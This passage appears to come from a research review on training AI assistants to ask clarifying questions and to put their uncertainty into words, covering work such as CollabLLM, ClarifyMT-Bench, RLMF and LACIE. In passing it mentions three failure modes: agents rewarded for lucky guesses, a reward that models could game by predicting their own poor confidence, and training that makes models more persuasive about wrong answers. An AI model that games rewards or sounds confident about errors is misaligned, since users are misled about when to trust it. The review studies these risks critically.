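With patient users and a fixed number of questions, training raised recovery by about 50 percentage points. Training made little difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so the gain comes from the conversation rather than from better guessing.

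When the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions. They could ask up to two per hidden detail, but on average they got between 0.5 and 4.8 fewer answers than with the fixed number, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The difference in recovery was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of questions, so the main problem was stopping too early. Training had always fixed the number of questions in advance, so the models had no practice in deciding when to stop.

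Training with impatient users apparently didn't teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, since that version recovered less than the other one even when the test users were impatient.

The trained models' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer, so a fixed number of questions doesn't mean a fixed amount of work for the user. When the models decided when to stop, much of what they learned was to ask and say more. Their advantage over the original model was 45 to 58 points, but it fell to between 6 and 17 points after adjustment for the number of questions and the length of the texts.

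### When a question doesn't lead to a right answer

Even a well-timed question helps only if the model can use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models on conversations about company accounts. In one conversation, a user asks for the net sales of a product category, and the assistant has to ask which year, because the table covers two.

Supervised training quickly taught the models when to ask. On ambiguous questions, Llama-3-8B correctly chose to ask 68% of the time, up from 0.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 71% of the time, up from 5%. Both still answered about 99% of the clear questions directly. But when they correctly asked, only 28% of Llama's final answers and 18% of Qwen's were correct.

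Su and Healey conclude that using the user's reply is the main bottleneck, but their figures don't fully isolate that step. If the model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", and a wrong final answer still counted as a failure. The models also got only 38% and 36% right on clear questions they answered directly, so part of the problem is reading tables and calculating. Whatever the cause, a low success rate makes asking less valuable. If a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a model that succeeds 28% of the time once it knows the right reading improves its chance of success by only 0.28 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11 when it asks instead of assuming the likelier one.

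Conversely, a model can succeed without having understood the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks on websites using first-person video of the user's surroundings. On 28 ambiguous tasks, an agent based on the model Terra succeeded 23 times and one based on Gemini 21 times. The Terra agent chose an item while at least two readings were still plausible in 20 of its successes, and the Gemini agent did so in 18. Each agent received a clarifying reply before choosing in only one of its successes. Rewarding success alone would reinforce these lucky guesses.

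### Unhelpful users

Most simulated users in these experiments cooperate, but *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes some who don't. It contains 6,120 short conversations built from 1,020 ambiguous requests, with six types of simulated user. The model should answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to say more, and ask again if the user is vague, goes off topic, contradicts themselves or gets facts wrong. The table shows how often four models made the right choice.

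| Model | Precise reply: should answer | Vague reply: should ask | Refusal: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 37% | 73% |

Luo and colleagues emphasize that models answer too early, especially later in a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B made the right choice 87% of the time on the first turn and 21% on the third. But in the same table, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the opposite error and kept asking questions in 85% of the conversations in which the user had refused to say more. A reward that only encourages questions would make that second error worse. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

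Luo and colleagues' own method, ClarifyAgent, involves no training. It uses five model calls per turn to track what is still missing and to classify the user as one of the six types. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 58% to 88%. But the test uses the same six types, and a user's type largely determines the right choice, so the gain could be smaller with people who don't fit any of them.

### Trials with people

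Yang and colleagues had experts and ordinary users compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models. The raters preferred CLAIM's responses to those of most other models more often than not, but they read the responses without having to answer the questions in them.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with a prompt to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants also finished 10.4% sooner than with the original model and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted one, which often asked needless questions. Some complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given. Everyone had to exchange at least eight turns, so the trial doesn't show how people would react to questions when they want a quick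 answer.

Pranav M R and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then wrote the final description, and an image generator produced the picture. The table compares the untrained model with the version trained on patient users.

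| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The participants got better images in less time and answered fewer questions, although they read and wrote more. The gain in similarity almost doubled but was still small on a scale where identical images score 1. A more similar image also may not satisfy the user more.

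People behaved differently from the simulated users, whose patience didn't depend on what the assistant asked. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have given enough useful information, which would explain why they answered fewer questions when the questions were better. The assistant in the trial kept asking until the participant stopped, so the trial doesn't test the models' tendency to stop too early. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone who wants a picture of a car may not have decided on its color and would have to choose one to answer a question about it.

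## Putting uncertainty into words, and how users respond

People mostly judge a model's confidence by its wording. "It was probably 1909" and "It was 1909" give the same date, but readers will trust the second more. A developer has to decide what words like "probably" should match before training a model to use them.

Putting a model's uncertainty into words can serve two aims. One is calibration, where the confidence expressed matches how often the answers are right. The other is faithfulness, where it matches the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from how consistent its answers are. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to each of 100 questions, and 70 of those answers are right. Calibrated wording would express about 70% confidence in each answer, while faithful wording, judged by consistency, would express near certainty.

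| Wording for all 100 answers | Calibrated? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain" | No, 30 points too high | Yes |
| "I'm about 70% sure" | Yes | No, 30 points too low |

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require an answer key, and it can reveal that a model writes "certainly" before an answer that changes on every attempt. But a perfectly faithful model expresses full confidence in an error it repeats on every attempt, so calibration matters more to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer.

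### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train mainly for faithfulness. Their method, RLMF, has the model write a confidence c between 0 and 1 after every sentence. To estimate the model's internal confidence g, they sample other answers to the same question, and a separate model judges whether each one agrees with the sentence. Agreement counts as 1, contradiction as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5, and g is the average. If 14 of 20 answers agree, 4 contradict the sentence and 2 are unclear, g is 15/20 = 0.75.

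The faithfulness reward is the average of 1 − (c − g)² over the sentences. This resembles the confidence term in RLCR, but the target is the model's consistency instead of the outcome. Faithfulness has a weight of 12 in the total reward, while correctness and calibration each have a weight of 1. Two further rewards cover the output format.

After each rollout, the program asks the model how confident it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The reply is a number from 0 to 1, F_pred. The program compares it with F_gold, the share of sentences in which c was within 0.10 of g:

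Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

Z is highest when the model judges its own faithfulness correctly. Let f be a rollout's weighted faithfulness reward, o the sum of its other rewards, and f̄ and ō the group averages. The advantage is

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄)(1 + Z) if f is above average

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise

In the following group, the first two rollouts are equally faithful, but the first gets more reinforcement because the model judged it better.

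| f − f̄ | F_gold | F_pred | Z | Faithfulness part of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | +1.19 |
| +0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.51 | +0.91 |
| −1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | −1.20 |

The third rollout gets no credit for its accurate self-judgment. If it did, a model could state bad confidence levels and benefit from predicting that they were bad. When Liu and colleagues applied the multiplier to whole groups, Llama-3.1-8B's faithfulness score fell from 0.84 to 0.69 and its accuracy from 41% to 19%.

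It is less clear how much the self-judgment itself contributes. Because the formula squares the error, a self-judgment that is off by 0.5 still gives a multiplier of 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. The method therefore nearly doubles the reinforcement of most above-average rollouts. A fixed multiplier could do the same without self-judgment, but the reported comparisons don't include one.

Liu and colleagues also report that Z rose during training, which they take as evidence of better self-assessment. But Z can rise when only the model's faithfulness improves. If a model always predicted 0.9 while its actual faithfulness improved from 0.3 to 0.8, Z would rise from 0.64 to 0.99.

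### Choosing the questions and the phrases

Liu and colleagues also use the model's own judgment to choose the training questions. Before training, the model answers each candidate question, hedging where it is unsure, then rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its internal confidence. They train on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

Questions with high ratings and questions with low ratings are both useful for training. In a test without the multiplier, training only on highly rated questions left Llama overconfident where its internal confidence was low, while training only on those with low ratings left it underconfident where its internal confidence was high. In the full method, Llama's average faithfulness score was 0.84 with self-selected questions, 0.80 with random questions and 0.79 with questions on which the model was measurably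 unfaithful. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.83, 0.76 and 0.72.

A second stage turns the confidence scores into phrases. Liu and colleagues collected people's ratings of how confident various hedges sound and used them to sort the hedges into bins 0.05 wide. For each sentence, the program draws 20 hedges from the bin that matches the sentence's confidence score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another language model, then picks suitable ones and rewrites the answer for the intended audience. Because this stage is separate, a company can change the style without repeating the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model reuse the same few phrases.

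Earlier training methods could produce odd sentences. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, a model trained on hedging templates wrote, "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." After RLMF and rewriting, the same base model named Sophia Lin and added that it wasn't very confident.

### What the 63% gain measures

Liu and colleagues trained four small models on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure people and works. They tested the models on ten datasets, including trivia, science, mathematics and questions with no answer. The competing methods, both from 2025, were MetaFaith, a prompt to hedge precisely, and faithful uncertainty tuning (FUT), a supervised method. "Standard RL" is RLMF without the self-judgment multiplier. The table shows average faithfulness scores, where 1 is perfect.

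| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Standard RL | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| RLMF, words | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The paper reports a relative gain in faithfulness of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning, which matches the increase from 0.51 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. For the other three models, the gain was about 9%. These figures don't measure accuracy or how well users make decisions.

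Qwen3-8B's standard run ended below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues note that standard training often led to gibberish in the answers, and that changing the settings didn't prevent it. When they chose the training questions by averaging 20 self-ratings instead of using one, standard training reached 0.62. RLMF seems to make training more stable, but the 63% figure is weak evidence of how much improvement to expect when standard training works.

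The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between stated and internal confidence, with every part of the model's range of internal confidence weighted equally. A score of 0.83 means an average gap of 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for random or constant confidence. If a model's internal confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, always stating 100% does score 0.5, but always stating 50% would give an average gap of 25 points and a score of 0.75, about the same as three of the standard runs. Of those three, at least the Llama run had learned more than to always state 50%. On PopQA answers with internal confidence below 10%, it scored 0.71, while always stating 50% would score about 0.55.

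RLMF did little harm to accuracy. It changed the three Qwen models' accuracy by at most 2 points and raised Llama's from 31% to 41%, while standard training cut Qwen3-4B's from 57% to 41%. The effect on calibration was mixed. Qwen3-8B's Brier score was 0.19 with RLMF and 0.26 with standard training, but Llama's was 0.26 with RLMF and 0.20 with standard training. Always stating 41% confidence would have given the RLMF-trained Llama a score of about 0.24. These scores use internal confidence, so they don't directly test the numbers or phrases a user would see.

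The models transferred well from PopQA to the other nine datasets, but they had already trained on 200 questions from each of the ten datasets in a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with internal confidence as the target. Without that stage, Qwen3-8B's scores average about 0.69 instead of 0.83.

Liu and colleagues also tested three larger commercial models, prompting them to hedge precisely. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. None of the three had been trained for this task, and newer models have since replaced them.

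Three graduate students who work with language models compared RLMF's wording with FUT's on 120 examples. They preferred RLMF's in 95% to 98% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness. These ratings show which text reads better, but the students didn't use the answers to make any decisions.

### Putting the reader in the reward

Two earlier methods, both from 2024, rewarded a model for its effect on a reader. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models with a simulated listener. A speaker model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model decided whether to accept each answer. The program removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to go by how confident the rest sounded. The outcomes ranked as follows:

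- best: the answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it
- worse: the answer is right but the listener rejects it
- worst: the answer is wrong but the listener accepts it

The speaker was then trained with DPO on pairs of answers ranked this way. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's confidence rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Training the speaker to prefer correct answers, without a listener, gave an AUROC of only 0.58.

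Five people then judged trivia answers presented as coming from a teammate. The table leaves out questions whose answers they already knew.

| Answer and decision | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. But the sample is small, and on a larger test with the simulated listener, recall (roughly the share of right answers it accepted) fell from 76% to 55% for the same model. This was partly because the model now declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from 1%. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, recall fell from 98% to 83%, so more cautious wording did lead the listener to accept fewer right answers.

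LACIE also changed the model's tone, often making it sound more authoritative or add details when it was right. After correctly dating the attack on Pearl Harbor to December, the trained model stated 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this annoying. A more serious risk is that training a model to get its right answers accepted also makes it more persuasive, which does harm when it mistakes a wrong answer for a right one.

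A listener who can only accept or reject an answer doesn't need to know whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a reader who makes forecasts. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and the reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

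For example, suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having condition A, 30% of B and 10% of C. One clinical note conveys these probabilities, and another leads the doctor to put the chance of A at 98% and of B and C at 1% each.

| True condition | Reward for the hedged note | Reward for the confident note |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| B | −1.20 | −4.61 |
| C | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| Average | −0.90 | −1.85 |

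The hedged note has the higher average reward. The model also can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose, which it can do when a log score applies only to its confidence in its own answer. Here the reward depends on the probability of the true answer, so leaving that answer out always lowers the reward.

Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each topic. Claude 2 then summarized the paragraphs, using how often each claim appeared to state a confidence in it, and the researchers trained Llama on these summaries. During reinforcement learning, two small networks stood in for the reader. One extracted the possible answers from Llama's paragraph, and the other assigned each answer a probability.

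Both simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version trained only for factual accuracy, and the trained model was at least as accurate. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew. With simulated readers, the gains carried over to science and biomedical questions. The claims in the model's biographies of 500 people were also better calibrated, although it had never trained on biographies. The biographies were more accurate too, partly because their claims were vaguer and so easier to get right.

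Liu and colleagues describe three later methods, all from 2025, that aim for faithfulness instead. One uses a prompt, another trains the model on template sentences, and the third changes the model's activations. RLMF's reward doesn't involve a reader either. It accounts for readers only through the average ratings of its hedges, so training can't correct a phrase that people misread in a particular context.

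### What people understand

The largest of these experiments on how people read uncertainty involved no training. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model's answer to each was right.

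In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' usual explanations. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

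The models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations didn't convey. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the answers. But the researchers had chosen questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident on these questions.

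In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The phrases strongly affected their estimates, which were higher when the phrase was more confident. Participants saw the phrases regardless of whether the answer was right, so a hedge could lower trust even in a right answer. For instance, one version of a physics explanation expressed doubt about the correct answer.

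Across the three models, people also trusted answers more when the explanations were long, but were no better at telling which answers were right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and the phrase. These results are a reason to be cautious about rewards like LACIE's, which can teach a model to add convincing detail.

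Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the cases in which a participant had happened to see a matching phrase, such as "I am not sure" when the token probabilities were low. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones for all three models. But no participant used a model whose wording was consistently reliable, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording.

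UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and said such tools "can be trained" to help users gauge uncertainty, but the experiment changed only the prompts.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, they chose an answer after seeing the model's. With GPT-3.5 they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model, and with PaLM 2 they got 45% right, compared with 47%. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that some answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to find better ones.

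Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite two other user studies from 2024. In one, first-person hedges made people less likely to rely too much on a model's answers. In the other, overconfident answers did lasting damage to people's trust in the system.

Even perfectly calibrated hedges will lead people to reject some right answers. If people reject every answer that a model gives with 40% confidence, they lose 40 right answers for every 60 errors they avoid.

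None of these experiments gave some people percentages and others phrases, so they don't show which format leads to better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues' participants also had to choose an answer using only their own knowledge and the model's response. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure" can order a test or ask a colleague, and a hedge is probably most useful when people have such options.
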